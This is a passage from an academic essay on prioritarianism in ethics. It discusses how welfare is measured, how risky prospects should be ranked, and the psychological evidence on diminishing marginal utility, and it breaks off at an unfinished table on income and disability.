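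A defender of Greaves has a good answer to this. The father could accept the mother's rule, since he can calculate w from w*. He would then say that compensation should be proportional to differences in w, though he wouldn't call these differences in welfare, and the parents would agree about the money as well as the rankings. If he rejects the rule, they have a real disagreement, but it is about what people are owed. In either case we can describe everything at stake without the word "welfare", and there seems to be nothing else for them to disagree about.

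Those who think the sizes are real can reply that a quantity's uses help determine its name. Suppose that the compensation people deserve, the gratitude they owe for a benefit and the regret they should feel about a loss all depend on w, while only attitudes to risk and the ranking of outcomes depend on w*. The father can still do all the calculations, but he uses "gain" for a number that has few of the uses we expect gains to have. By Greaves's own standards of interpretation, w would then be the better meaning of "gain". Broome's strategy of looking for numbers that recur in different kinds of weighing would also support w if enough kinds of weighing used it. If most of these practices depended on w* instead, the same reasoning would favour the father.

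Confident judgements about particular cases can also rule out a measure of welfare. If people can know that the healthy child would gain more, as Nagel supposed, then w* isn't a permissible way of making "welfare" more precise, and stipulating it would break Greaves's rule. Someone who is sure about that comparison, about choosing the city and about the premises of Harsanyi's theorem has to conclude that vNM utility doesn't measure welfare, as Sen and Weymark suspected. Greaves could answer that an interpretation has to fit our use of the word as a whole, so one confident comparison might be mistaken. The dispute between the parents is therefore verbal only if our comparisons of gains are too few or too uncertain to rule out either measure.

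## What choices under risk can decide

Suppose that one of Nagel's children faces an even chance of living at 10 or at 20. Even with no one else involved, we can ask how much the possible gain counts against the possible loss. If a unit of w at a low level is a larger amount of welfare, it should also be larger when we compare two ways this child's life could turn out. If it counts for more only for moral reasons, it may have no extra weight when we consider only the child's own interests. Choices under risk are therefore the main test of whether priority belongs in the measure.

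To apply the test, let w be the measure that an independent account of welfare supports. Let h be the function of w whose expected value ranks prospects for one person, so that one prospect is better for the child than another if its expected value of h(w) is higher.

### Three answers for an only child

A prioritarian might rank prospects by the expected sum of g(w), where g(w) = −1/w. On this ranking, if only one person is affected, the gamble is as good overall as living at 13⅓ for certain. How good the gamble is for the child depends on h.

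| h(w) | Certain level as good for the child as the gamble | Certain level as good overall | How 14 for certain compares with the gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| w | 15 | 13⅓ | Worse for the child, better overall |
| √w | 14.6 | 13⅓ | Worse for the child, better overall |
| −1/w | 13⅓ | 13⅓ | Better for the child, better overall |

If h is a straight line, Bernoulli's hypothesis is true of w, and we can't build priority into the measure while keeping both Bernoulli's hypothesis and the correct ranking of prospects for the child. The expected total of w* still gives the prioritarian's overall ranking of prospects. But anyone who takes w* to be welfare and applies Bernoulli's hypothesis to it must say that 14 for certain is better for the child than the gamble, when it is worse. They could avoid this by denying Bernoulli's hypothesis for w*. But the gap between 13⅓ and 15 would remain, and they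 would have to explain, as the prioritarian did, why it is better overall to give the only person affected a worse prospect.

If h and g are the same curve, as in Greaves's primitivist prioritarianism, all of the priority can be built into the measure, because w* then ranks prospects correctly both for the child and overall.

If h is curved but differs from g, only part of the priority can be built into the measure of welfare. When h is √w, the child's vNM utility is u = √w, and in terms of u the priority function −1/w becomes −1/u², which is still concave. The unweighted sum of u is 7.63 for the city and 8 for the suburb, so a parent who chooses the city is giving more priority to the worse off than the child's attitude to risk could explain.

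The leftover weight can also favor the better off. Suppose h is −1/w and g is only √w. In units of vNM utility, this prioritarian gives extra weight to better-off people and thinks that moving a unit from a better-off person to a worse-off one makes things worse. Whether someone gives priority to the worse off can therefore depend on whether we measure welfare by w or by vNM utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that in such mixed cases, prioritarians and utilitarians who add up w both violate ex ante Pareto, so neither can use that principle against the other.

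### Three rules for ranking prospects

A ranking of outcomes doesn't settle how to rank risky prospects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes three rules that prioritarians might use, all of which give the same ranking when the outcome is certain. Let p_j be the probability of state j (heads or tails, say) and w_ij the welfare of person i in that state.

Ex post prioritarianism takes the expected sum of g, which is the rule used so far:

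Σ_j p_j Σ_i g(w_ij).

Ex ante prioritarianism works out each person's expected welfare first, then applies g and adds:

Σ_i g(Σ_j p_j w_ij).

The third rule replaces each outcome with its equally distributed equivalent, the level e_j that would be exactly as good if all N people had it, so that N·g(e_j) = Σ_i g(w_ij). It then ranks prospects by the expected value of that level:

Σ_j p_j e_j.

Suppose Bernoulli's hypothesis is true of w. If a coin lands heads, Carlie will be at 80 and Dave at 20, and if it lands tails they will be the other way round. The alternative is (50, 50) for certain. The Pigou-Dalton principle implies that (50, 50) is better than both (80, 20) and (20, 80), so it is better however the coin lands. The principle of state dominance then implies that the certain prospect is better. But Carlie and Dave each have an expected welfare of 50 either way, so ex ante Pareto implies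 that the two prospects are equally good.

The conflict gets worse if the equal outcome is slightly lower. If g is the square root, (80, 20) is exactly as good as (45, 45), so (48, 48) is better than either result of the coin toss. But each person's expected welfare is 2 units lower with (48, 48) than with the toss.

| Prospect | Each person's expected welfare | Ex post score | Ex ante score | Expected equally distributed equivalent |
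|---|---|---|---|---|
| (80, 20) or (20, 80) | 50 | 13.42 | 14.14 | 45 |
| (48, 48) for certain | 48 | 13.86 | 13.86 | 48 |

An ex ante prioritarian prefers the toss, knowing that they will judge its outcome to be worse than (48, 48). Prioritarians who use either of the other rules prefer (48, 48), which is a worse prospect for both people.

As long as Bernoulli's hypothesis holds, nobody who accepts the Pigou-Dalton principle can satisfy both state dominance and ex ante Pareto. Egalitarians therefore face the same choice as prioritarians. Utilitarians avoid it because they think (80, 20), with a total of 100, is better than (48, 48). Prioritarians can reply that anyone who cares about distribution at all faces this conflict, and that utilitarians escape it only by rejecting a principle about outcomes that many people find compelling.

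If we call √w "welfare", the ex post formula becomes expected total welfare, which is the usual utilitarian rule, but the ex ante formula does not. A utilitarian who adds up √w and an ex ante prioritarian rank all outcomes the same way, but the utilitarian prefers (48, 48) to the coin toss and the ex ante prioritarian prefers the toss. They disagree about what to do, so their dispute can't be just about the word "welfare".

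### Olga's gamble

Technical prioritarianism, as Greaves calls it, combines the ex post rule with the claim that welfare is vNM utility. She illustrates a problem with this view using one person, Olga, who can have a gamble with an even chance of 0 or 9, or 4 for certain, measured in vNM utility. The gamble has the higher expected utility, 4.5, so it is better for her. But a technical prioritarian who applies the square root to utility judges the certain 4 better overall, because the square root of 4 is 2, while the average of the square roots of 0 and 9 is 1.5.

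Greaves considers this a "really bad result", even by prioritarian standards. Egalitarians can sometimes defend a violation of ex ante Pareto. Suppose a gamble gives either 9 to Jocasta and 0 to Olga, or 0 to Jocasta and 9 to Olga. The gamble is better for both women than 4 each for certain, but it is sure to leave one far worse off than the other, and an egalitarian may think this inequality matters more. Prioritarians can't use this defence, and when Olga is alone there is no inequality to object to.

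A primitivist would say that 0, 9 and 4 are already the square roots of Olga's welfare levels, which are 0, 81 and 16. On this view, we have no reason to take the square root again, so the gamble is better overall as well as better for her.

### One patient or two

In 2009, Michael Otsuka and Alex Voorhoeve used a similar case to argue that prioritarians overlook the difference between cases involving one person and cases involving two. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, Anandi will develop either a severe or a slight impairment, with equal probability, and doctors must treat her before they know which. These are her welfare levels under each treatment.

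| | Severe impairment | Slight impairment | Expected welfare | Expected square root |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat for severe | 4 | 7 | 5.5 | 2.323 |
| Treat for slight | 2 | 10 | 6 | 2.288 |

An ex post prioritarian who uses the square root treats Anandi for the severe impairment. Otsuka and Voorhoeve object that treating her for the slight impairment is better for her, and that no one else's interests count against it.

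Now suppose that Bernard will certainly develop the severe impairment and Chimwala the slight one, and that doctors can treat only one of them. Treatment would raise Bernard from 2 to 4 or Chimwala from 7 to 10. The ex post scores are 4.646 for treating Bernard and 4.576 for treating Chimwala. These are twice the scores in Anandi's case, so the prioritarian must weigh the two treatments in the same way. Otsuka and Voorhoeve think that if doctors treat Chimwala, Bernard can complain that the benefit went to someone better off than he is, a complaint nobody could make on Anandi's behalf. They argue that prioritarians ignore this complaint and so fail to respect the separateness of persons.

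Greaves sets out the two objections as judgements about three questions: which gamble is better for one person, which gamble is better overall, and which distribution between two people is better. According to the critics, the answer may change when we go from one person to two, but not when we go from what is better for one person to what is better overall, and technical prioritarians get both wrong.

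Building the curve into the measure answers only the objection about Anandi. If h is the square root, treatment for the severe impairment is in her own interests, so the doctors don't act against them by giving it. But the weights in her case are still the same as those between Bernard and Chimwala. Someone who thinks Bernard deserves more priority than Anandi's worse future must accept a weight that applies only when people's interests conflict, which no measure of one person's welfare can include. Greaves doubts that the separateness of persons requires such a difference.

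Ex ante prioritarians do make the distinction. With the square root, they treat Anandi for the slight impairment, because her expected welfare is higher, and treat Bernard rather than Chimwala. But in doing so they violate state dominance.

### Does priority count the same thing twice?

Both the Olga and the Anandi cases depend on how we measure welfare. Parfit left the measure open, but Otsuka argues in *Prioritarianism and the Measure of Utility* that prioritarians can't. In his example, a teenage boy has an even chance of developing a serious disability. Living in the city would help him if he does, and living in the suburb would help him slightly more if he doesn't. Otsuka gives the decision to an aunt because parents have a special duty to look after their children's interests. She is a manager who must immediately post the boy's parent to one place or the other, and she can't ask the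 boy what he wants.

Otsuka thinks the aunt may choose the suburb. He accepts that some things are good for people whether or not they want them, but holds that a person's preferences, if fully informed, rational and self-interested, determine how much good these things do that person. If such preferences obey expected utility theory, these amounts of good are vNM utilities. The suburb has the higher expected utility, so the boy would rationally prefer it. If the aunt had to choose the city, she would be acting against the boy's interests, though no one else's are at stake.

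The boy's preferences would also reflect how much relief matters when life is going badly. Parfit argued for priority by comparing someone whose life is going badly with a climber whose pain is outweighed by her achievement and the view. He thought we have more reason to relieve the first person's pain, even if both pains are equally great. Otsuka replies that equal pains may be unequal harms. If it is rational to care more about relief when life is going badly, then relief is a larger benefit in that case, and an aunt who also gave it priority would be counting the same thing twice.

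Otsuka's conclusion is narrower than Broome's. He thinks there is still reason to favour the worse off of two children, because they have competing claims. The double counting happens only when someone applies a priority function to one person's possible futures.

A prioritarian could accept expected utility theory as an account of rational preference but deny that vNM utility measures welfare. Otsuka argues that Parfit can't do this, because Parfit defined the life that is best for someone as the one they have most self-interested reason to want. But this definition only ranks lives and doesn't determine how much better one is than another. If h is concave, the boy could rationally prefer the city even though the suburb offers a larger possible gain in w, and the aunt could choose the city without acting against his interests. In that case, the charge of double counting fails, but the weight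 can't be purely moral.

This reply requires a measure that doesn't come from risk. Otsuka discusses one from health economics, the time trade-off, in which people say how many years in full health they would accept in place of a longer life with an illness. The standard version counts every extra year in the same condition as an equal benefit. Researchers who want to relax this assumption usually ask people about gambles to find out how fast the benefit of extra years diminishes, which brings risk back into the measure.

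### What prioritarians reply

Rabinowicz would accept the conflicts in these cases, since he thinks prioritarians should reject the Pareto principle for risky prospects (ex ante Pareto) and keep it for outcomes. His view covers even a Robinson Crusoe with nobody else to consider, so he would say that Olga's gamble is better for her but worse overall.

Giving up ex ante Pareto also lets Rabinowicz answer Jensen, who saw no real difference between two measures that put a child's prospects in the same order. The two measures now order the prospects differently. Expected w ranks an even chance of 10 or 20 above a certain 14, which matches what is better for the child, while expected g(w) ranks it below, which matches what is better overall. We can therefore tell the measures apart without fine judgements about how much larger one gain is than another.

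Rabinowicz's view requires a sharp distinction between outcomes and prospects. Decision theorists usually regard the distinction as provisional, because anything we call an outcome leaves further details uncertain. Living at 10, for example, might include an even chance of a good or a bad old age. Rabinowicz acknowledges that he departs from this view. For him, it must matter whether an outcome is final, because the Pareto principle applies only to final outcomes.

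Parfit defended priority in one-person cases by appealing to caution. He thought that when we choose for someone else and don't know what they want, we should avoid some risks that they could rationally take for themselves. Otsuka answers with the case of an unconscious stranger who is equally likely to wake up healthy or very severely disabled. A doctor can give him a treatment that would make the disability less severe, but would cause a slight stroke if he was going to be healthy. The stroke would harm him slightly more than the milder disability would benefit him. A prioritarian doctor would still give the treatment, because the stranger would be worse off in the outcome where it helps, but a doctor who is cautious about taking risks with other people's lives would not. Greaves objects instead that caution is about how we ought to act, and so can't show that 4 for certain is a better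 prospect than Olga's gamble.

Parfit also proposed a hybrid view that gives priority weight both to people's expected welfare and to their actual welfare. If we use the square root for both and add the two scores, Anandi should have the treatment for the slight impairment, by 4.74 to 4.67, while Bernard should still get his treatment ahead of Chimwala. The hybrid can therefore treat a one-person case differently from a two-person case. It doesn't always do so. Otsuka finds that it still favours the city for the teenager in his example.

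The hybrid can also violate both principles that conflicted earlier. It gives Carlie and Dave's coin toss a score of 27.56. A guaranteed (48, 48) scores 27.71, so it ranks above the toss, even though it is a worse prospect for both of them. A guaranteed (46, 46) scores 27.13, so it ranks below the toss, even though it is better than either result of the toss.

One of several replies by the philosopher Nils Holtug, summarised in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, is that priority seems right even for a single person. A child called Friedrich might have a bad future or a good one, and in each he would receive a benefit worth 5 units to him. Holtug finds it plausible that the benefit has more moral value in the bad future. But the benefit is assumed to be equally large in both. If Bernoulli's hypothesis holds and the two futures are equally likely, a self-interested Friedrich who could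 have the benefit in only one of them wouldn't mind which. Anyone who thinks he should want it in the bad one is judging it to be worth more to him there, which is evidence about h and not about moral weight.

Holtug has also defended factualism, the view that we should judge a choice by its actual outcome. On this view, Anandi should get the treatment for the impairment she will in fact develop. That treatment is also best for her, so prudence and morality agree. Her doctors don't know which treatment that is, so Holtug would give them a separate procedure for deciding. If he is right, the value of a gamble to a person is not a basic fact about their good, and we lose our best way of testing whether the curve is part of welfare.

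Adler and Holtug suggest instead that priority is a principle for resolving conflicts between people, so it never applies to Anandi's case. This fits the judgement that her case differs from Bernard's. But a great deal then depends on whether there is any conflict at all. Suppose that treating Anandi for the slight impairment would cost a stranger a thousandth of a unit of welfare. If the priority weights now apply to everyone involved, the doctors must switch to the other treatment, mainly because of how it affects Anandi. Adler and Holtug would need to explain how the weights can start to apply without such an abrupt change.

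### Priority without aversion to risk

Toby Ord thinks that ex post prioritarians have a worse problem than violating ex ante Pareto. *Must Prioritarians be Antiegalitarian?* (Alexandrie 2023) discusses his example. One prospect gives two people an even chance of (4, 4) or (100, 100), and the other gives them (36, 49) for certain. The gamble is certain to leave them equally well off, and each has an expected welfare of 52. But if we sum the square roots of their welfare, the gamble has an expected score of 12 and (36, 49) scores 13. An ex post prioritarian who uses this measure therefore prefers an option that is worse in expectation for both people and also less equal, although many people became prioritarians because they liked more equal distributions.

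Alexandrie shows that prioritarians can avoid this without giving up expected utility theory. The theory requires them to maximise the expected value of some number that is higher for better outcomes, but that number can be the equally distributed equivalent instead of the sum of g(w). The equivalent is 42.25 for (36, 49) and either 4 or 100 for the gamble, with an average of 52, so the gamble now ranks higher. This rule is averse to inequality between people but neutral about a risk that they all share, and when there is only one person it gives the same ranking as expected welfare. It favours the gamble for Olga and, for Anandi, the treatment for the slight impairment.

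But the rule makes the choice depend on people the choice doesn't affect. Let Olga's numbers be her welfare, and suppose she has a neighbour who will be at 100 whatever happens. If Olga takes 4 for certain, the equally distributed equivalent is 36. If she gambles, it is 25 or 42.25, or about 33.6 on average. The certain 4 is now better overall, although the gamble was better when Olga was alone. Many prioritarians value separability because they think unaffected people shouldn't make this kind of difference. This rule satisfies separability for outcomes but violates it for risky prospects.

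The renaming also fails here. Someone who calls √w "welfare" and maximises its expected total ranks all outcomes as this prioritarian does but, unlike the prioritarian, chooses (36, 49) in Ord's example.

### Defining priority by risk alone

In the case of the only child, a gamble was worth 15 to the child and 13⅓ overall. We can describe that gap without saying how large any gain is, by comparing which prospects are better for the child with which are better overall. McCarthy uses such comparisons to define prioritarianism without a measure of welfare.

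McCarthy's Priority Principle can be explained with three welfare levels: high, middle and low. Suppose that living at the middle level for certain is exactly as good for a person as an even chance of the high level or the low one. A utilitarian would then say that having everyone at the middle level is exactly as good overall as having everyone share the same gamble. According to the Priority Principle, it is better for everyone to be at the middle level. Inequality can't be the reason, because everyone is equally well off whatever happens.

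McCarthy adds two conditions that utilitarians also accept. Under Anteriority, two prospects are equally good if each person faces the same chances of each welfare level in both. This excludes egalitarians who care whether everyone wins or loses together. Under Two-Stage Anonymity, it makes no difference which people get which levels within any one branch of a lottery. Tossing a coin to decide who is better off is therefore no better than simply choosing someone, which excludes people who value equal chances for their own sake.

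McCarthy thinks the Pigou-Dalton principle is ambiguous, so he does not start from it. A "unit of welfare" could be a unit on a measure based on direct comparisons of gains, or a unit of vNM utility, and studies of people's preferences have found that the corresponding measures differ. He doubts that anyone has reliable intuitions about transfers of vNM utility, which takes several axioms and a mathematical construction to define.

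Broome's demand that prioritarians say how they measure welfare is no objection to this definition. The definition also counts the mother who agrees with the father on every ranking as a utilitarian, because she thinks that each gamble is worth as much overall as it is to the child. McCarthy proves that if we add the axioms of expected utility theory and measure welfare by vNM utility, his prioritarians are the technical prioritarians, who would turn down Olga's gamble.

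Alexandrie objects that the definition leaves out people who rank every outcome as prioritarians do. Nobody who uses the equally distributed equivalent accepts the Priority Principle or Anteriority. Parfit's lecture was about distribution between people and didn't mention risk, so it is odd to make a claim about risk central to his view. Alexandrie thinks the ambiguity of the Pigou-Dalton principle may be a reason to doubt it, but not to think that prioritarians mean something else.

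### Why McCarthy rejects the view he defines

McCarthy looks for a reason why the overall ranking should be more averse to risk than the ranking for one person, and concludes that the best argument he can find fails. The argument starts from Rawls's point that one person's gain doesn't compensate another for a loss. When someone faces a gamble, the chance of a gain can compensate them for the risk of a loss, since both are theirs. But if they lose, the life they might have had does nothing to improve the one they have. So if we look at the possible lives separately, we may be less willing to trade one against the other. McCarthy objects that saying the chance of a gain compensates someone only means that the gamble is as good for them as the certainty. It doesn't explain why, so it gives no reason for the overall ranking to be different.

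His other objection is that the Priority Principle adds no new overall rankings, because a utilitarian can defend any overall ranking that a prioritarian defends by ranking prospects for a person differently. A prioritarian says that Olga's gamble is better for her than 4 for certain but worse overall. A utilitarian can reach the same overall verdict by saying that the gamble is worse for her. The utilitarian's account is simpler because it needs only one ranking when only one person exists, while the prioritarian's needs two. McCarthy therefore recommends that philosophers adopt the convention that, when only one person exists, what is better overall is what is better for that person. He doesn't claim that this follows from what the words already mean.

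This is the renaming again, but it now changes the ranking of prospects for Olga as well as the sizes of her gains. That ranking also determines what a friend should advise her to do for her own sake and, if Otsuka is right, what she would rationally prefer.

McCarthy replies that we have no special access to what is good for someone under risk. Learning that welfare is happiness, for instance, doesn't tell us whether mild unhappiness for certain is better than an even chance of great happiness or misery. He thinks Adler begs the question by appealing to rational preference. A rational prioritarian who was the only person in the world might prefer what is worse for herself because it is better overall, so her preferences would not show what was good for her.

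But a convention has to fit the judgements we do have. Suppose someone would advise Olga to take the gamble for her own sake, but would still think it better overall if she had 4. On McCarthy's convention, one of those judgements has to change. A primitivist or a follower of Greaves can redescribe the mother's view without changing any of her advice, but nobody can do the same for this person.

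## Whether people's judgements are about welfare or about resources

Thinking that Nagel should move to the city, or that Dolores should get the gelato, gives someone a reason to accept a priority function only if they are weighing amounts of welfare. We have far more practice at sharing out money, food and time, which usually do less good for people who already have plenty. If we make the same allowance when weighing welfare, we will discount a gain to someone well off even when its size already takes diminishing returns into account.

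This explanation casts doubt on the redescription as well as the weight. Broome could say that a parent who moves to the city chooses rightly and only misdescribes a larger gain as a smaller one. But if the parent mistakenly discounts the healthy child's gain twice, the choice itself may be wrong, and a measure that reproduces it, such as w*, would have the mistake built in.

### Ng's illusion

Suppose that welfare depends only on income and equals ten times the square root of income in thousands of pounds. Someone on £16,000 has a welfare of 40, and someone on £64,000 has a welfare of 80. A small rise in income adds twice as much to the poorer person's welfare. If we then take the square root of welfare, the same rise counts for 2.8 times as much when it goes to the poorer person. A utilitarian accepts the factor of two and thinks the extra weight is an error.

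Ng (1990), in *Welfarism and Utilitarianism*, calls the error of treating units of welfare like units of money "utility illusion", and suggests that it may explain why people want equality of welfare as such. Money has diminishing returns because we want it for something else. Ng thinks that we ultimately want only welfare, which he defines as happiness, so there is nothing further that extra welfare could bring us less and less of. Someone who discounts a rise in welfare from 80 to 81 because 80 is already a lot makes this error.

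Ng also imagines a mother of five who can take her worst-off child to a mountain resort, which would slightly improve the child's health, or stay at home with all of them. The children's welfare would be (10, 10, 10, 10, 9) if she goes and (900, 900, 900, 900, 8) if she stays. He says that no sane mother would go. These numbers already include every effect of the choice, such as any gain in family harmony from treating the children more equally. People who forget this may favour the more equal outcome because they count such benefits twice.

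The example is a strong objection to leximin, which implies that the mother should go, but not to milder forms of priority. Even −1/w, which ranks the city higher in Nagel's case, implies that she should stay. In the Atkinson family, going is better only if γ exceeds about 9.3.

Ng accepts that factual arguments alone can't disprove a basic value judgement. If he is right about the illusion, prioritarians lose some of the intuitive support for their view, but the view could still be true. He relies on his separate argument from just noticeable differences to show that the view is false.

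### Judging distributions of ratings

Greene and Baron (2001), in *Intuitions about declining marginal utility*, tested whether people discount twice. In two studies, subjects judged how desirable various distributions of money or life expectancy were, and they were less sensitive to changes at the high end of each scale. They also rated the utility of individuals' outcomes, and these ratings showed diminishing returns too. The subjects then judged distributions described by utility ratings instead of dollars or years.

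A utilitarian who took the ratings at face value would have counted every point equally, but the subjects discounted high ratings to an equivalent degree, "as if utility had utility that declined marginally". Greene and Baron conclude that people were applying a sensible rule of thumb too broadly, and that this may explain one classic objection to utilitarian distributions.

A prioritarian would discount high ratings too, so the discount alone doesn't show that anyone made a mistake. But people discounted ratings about as much as they discounted goods, which is more telling. To see why, suppose that in outcome A one person has £16,000 and another £64,000, while in outcome B both have £35,000. On the formula above, the ratings are 40 and 80 in A, and about 59 each in B.

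| Judge | Choice when told the incomes | Choice when told the ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian, who adds up the ratings | A | A |
| Prioritarian, who adds up the square roots of the ratings | B | B |
| Someone who adds up the square roots of whatever numbers they see | A | B |

The utilitarian and the prioritarian convert incomes into welfare before judging, so their judgements don't depend on how we describe the outcomes. The prioritarian discounts high incomes more steeply than high ratings, because the discount on income includes both curves. The third judge applies the same curve to incomes and ratings, and so makes contradictory judgements. Greene and Baron's subjects look more like the third judge than like consistent prioritarians.

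Building the curve into the measure of welfare doesn't remove the contradiction. Suppose a utilitarian thinks the ratings exaggerate gains at the top, and that their square roots are the true amounts of welfare. This utilitarian chooses B on either description, as the prioritarian does. The third judge's answers still don't fit any single ranking of the two outcomes, whatever we call welfare.

The contradiction also leaves open which answer to give up. A prioritarian could keep B and say the third judge forgot about priority when thinking about incomes. But people have much more experience comparing incomes than comparing distributions of welfare ratings, so the second judgement seems more likely to be the mistake. This is a reason to trust intuitions about bare numbers such as (20, 10) and (25, 9) less.

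### What it takes to explain an intuition away

Caviola and Greene, in *Moral Psychology and Utilitarianism*, suggest that prioritarian arguments may gain support because people confuse utility with wealth. They think psychology can cast doubt on an intuition when combined with a moral premise that hardly anyone disputes, but they don't claim that it can prove utilitarianism.

Their main example is a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless someone stops it with the body of a man on a footbridge. In one study, 59 per cent of people approved of dropping him through a trapdoor by hitting a switch, but only 31 per cent approved of pushing him by hand. Almost nobody believes that using muscular force should matter morally, so we have some reason to distrust the stronger reaction against pushing.

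In the case of priority, no one disputes that the way we describe a distribution can't affect how good it is. This counts against the third judge in the table, but not against the prioritarian, who gives the same answer on both descriptions. To show that the prioritarian is double counting, we would need the premise that a unit of welfare matters equally at every level, which prioritarians deny.

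People may also favour equal ratings for reasons unrelated to diminishing returns. Sheskin and Baumard (2016), in *Switching Away from Utilitarianism*, point out that people make non-utilitarian judgements about healthcare, income distribution and punishment. They suggest that moral judgement is generally non-utilitarian, rather than utilitarian with occasional lapses. If so, Greene and Baron's subjects might have preferred equal ratings because they seemed fairer. This would explain why they didn't just add up the ratings, but not why they discounted ratings and goods to the same degree. It would also do little to support prioritarianism, since a concern for fairness may be a concern about the gaps between people.

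### Caution about welfare

In one experiment, Greene and Baron found a similar pattern with gambles. People were averse to risk whether the prizes were amounts of money or amounts of utility. If only one person has anything at stake in a gamble, neither a dislike of inequality nor the view that one person's claim is stronger than another's can explain the caution.

Ng thinks this caution is irrational. It makes sense to be averse to risks to income, because the next thousand pounds usually adds less to our welfare than the last. But welfare is what we ultimately want, so he thinks we should maximise expected welfare, as long as the welfare numbers already include feelings such as anxiety and excitement. If he were one of the five children and didn't know which, he would want his mother to maximise their total welfare, since that would maximise his own expected welfare.

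This is Bernoulli's hypothesis, presented as a requirement of rationality. But wanting welfare for its own sake doesn't tell us how to weigh a possible gain against a possible loss. A parent who thinks that an even chance of 10 or 20 units of welfare is only as good for a child as a certain 13⅓ can still prefer more welfare to less in every choice without risk. If the numbers already include any anxiety, Ng can fairly ask what the parent is being cautious about. The parent may answer that a loss from a low level is worse for the child than an equal loss from a high one, but then Broome will ask in what sense the losses are equal.

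Being risk averse about the ratings would be a contradiction if they were vNM utilities, but a rating of how good an outcome is for someone need not be a vNM utility. The subjects' risk aversion might therefore show that h, the function that ranks prospects for one person, is concave in the ratings. Primitivist prioritarians would expect this, since their view uses the same curve for risk and for distribution.

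If people discount high ratings in gambles much as they do in distributions, it is harder to defend Parfit's idea that the extra weight on gains to the worse off is purely moral, because the simplest explanation is that both discounts have the same source. That source could be the rule of thumb that Greene and Baron describe, or a sound judgement that gains at low levels do more for a person. If it is a sound judgement, the discount belongs in the measure of welfare.

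### Aversion to inequality and aversion to risk

People can also want an equal society for selfish reasons. If people don't know what position they would have in a society, choosing it is like entering a lottery over its incomes. A cautious person would then choose a fairly equal society even if they cared about nobody else.

*Are People Inequality-Averse, or Just Risk-Averse?* (Carlsson, Daruvala and Johansson-Stenman, 2005) measured aversion to risk and to inequality through choices between imagined societies and lotteries. The median relative risk aversion, a standard index of caution about income, was between 2 and 3. Someone with an index of 2 would value an even chance of £10,000 or £20,000 the same as about £13,300 for certain, and someone with an index of 3 the same as about £12,600. Most people were also willing to pay to live in a more equal society. Women and left-wing voters were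 more averse to both risk and inequality.

Someone who would accept a lower income to live in a more equal society is doing more than insuring themselves against a bad position in it, but they may not be a prioritarian. If they expect a more equal society to be safer or friendlier, they are giving up income for their own welfare, and w should include that benefit. If they dislike the inequality itself, they are an egalitarian in Parfit's sense. The model used by Carlsson and colleagues allows social welfare to fall as someone on a high income gets richer, which a prioritarian could accept only if the extra income harmed somebody.

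Suppose a different experiment avoids these problems. It asks someone to choose between gambles over their own income and, separately, to distribute income among strangers. The person ranks the gambles by the expected value of −1/m and the distributions by the sum of −1/m², where m is income. They are more averse to inequality in income than to risk in income, but what this implies about priority depends on how income affects welfare.

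| If a person's welfare is | Attitude to risks to their own welfare | Priority for the worse off |
|---|---|---|
| ln m | Averse | Yes |
| −1/m | Neutral | Yes |
| −1/m² | Risk-seeking | None |

The gap between the two attitudes shows that the person isn't just applying their own caution about income to the strangers, but it can't show how much of either curve comes from the way income affects welfare. If there were no gap, we still couldn't tell whether the person was neutral about both risk and inequality in welfare, or averse to both. We would need to measure welfare separately, as Greene and Baron tried to do with their ratings.

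Even with such a measure, a gap might exist only because people are more cautious on behalf of strangers than for themselves, as Parfit recommended.

### Equal relief from equal pain

Prioritarians can avoid the suspicion about numbers by describing the benefits concretely. Suppose two strangers have equally bad headaches, and we have one pill, which would spare either of them an hour of the same pain. One has had a wretched life and the other a happy one. People judging this case don't have to convert income into welfare, and they have no welfare rating to mistake for an amount of goods. Someone who would give the pill to the stranger with the wretched life seems to share Parfit's view that relief matters more in a bad life.

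A utilitarian could make the same choice to break a tie. We can rule this out by supposing that the pill would work for 50 minutes in the first stranger and 60 in the second. If we still want to give it to the first, we seem to be choosing the smaller benefit.

Otsuka's reply to Parfit was that equal pains may be unequal harms. That reply applies here too, since the first stranger may have more to gain from the pill. Ng can't easily give this answer, because he thinks welfare is happiness. On his view, relief from the same pain for the same time should benefit both strangers equally, unless it also affects how they feel later.

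Ng could say that we are imagining such later effects, perhaps that the kindness would cheer the first stranger more. He could also say that the habit doesn't depend on numbers. Worse-off people usually do gain more from help, so we may favour them automatically even when they don't. But Greene and Baron's main evidence concerns how people discount amounts of goods and ratings, so it supports this broader claim less.

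We could test this as in the case of Nagel's parent, by asking people how much the pill would improve each stranger's life before asking who should get it. If they say the first stranger would gain less but still choose that stranger, Ng would have to argue that they are wrong about how much the benefit matters.

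## How income and health policy divide measure from weight

An economist who advises on taxes can observe people's incomes but not their welfare. To work out how much more a pound matters when it goes to a poor person, the economist needs to know how income affects welfare and how much priority the worse off should get. Both factors usually make a pound matter more when it goes to the poor, but a government's ranking of income distributions doesn't by itself show how much each contributes.

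### Two curves behind one number

Suppose that everyone's welfare is a power of their income m:

w = m^(1−η).

Here η is between 0 and 1, and a larger η means that the benefit of extra income diminishes faster. Now apply an Atkinson priority function with γ below 1. Leaving out a constant factor, each person contributes

g(w) = w^(1−γ) = m^((1−η)(1−γ)).

The exponent on income is 1 − (η + γ − ηγ). Rankings of incomes therefore reveal only η + γ − ηγ, which we can call the total curvature. If η and γ are both 0.5, the total curvature is 0.75.

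Suppose one person has a sixteenth of another's income. With a total curvature of 0.75, an extra pound counts 16^0.75 = 8 times as much if it goes to the poorer person. Many pairs of curves give this result.

| η | γ | How many times as much welfare the poorer person gets from a pound | How many times as much each unit of that welfare counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0 | 8 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 4 | 2 |
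| 0.25 | 0.67 | 2 | 4 |
| 0 | 0.75 | 1 | 8 |

The utilitarian in the first row, who thinks the benefit of extra income diminishes quickly, would set the same taxes as the prioritarian in the last row, who thinks it doesn't diminish at all.

### Someone who gets less from the same income

The agreement depends on everyone getting the same welfare from the same income. Suppose that η and γ are both 0.5, but a disability means that one person gets only a quarter as much welfare from any given income as other people do. At equal incomes, an extra pound adds a quarter as much to this person's welfare. But because their welfare is a quarter of the usual level, the square root gives each unit of it twice the weight, so the extra pound counts half as much as it would for anyone else.

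A utilitarian who has built the priority into the income curve gets a different answer. They use the steeper curve, with η = 0.75, and multiply the disabled person's curve by 0.25 because they know that person benefits only a quarter as much from a pound. The rules divide £100,000 between the disabled person and someone without the disability as follows.

| Rule | Weight on the disabled person's pound at equal incomes | Disabled person's share |
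|---|---|---|
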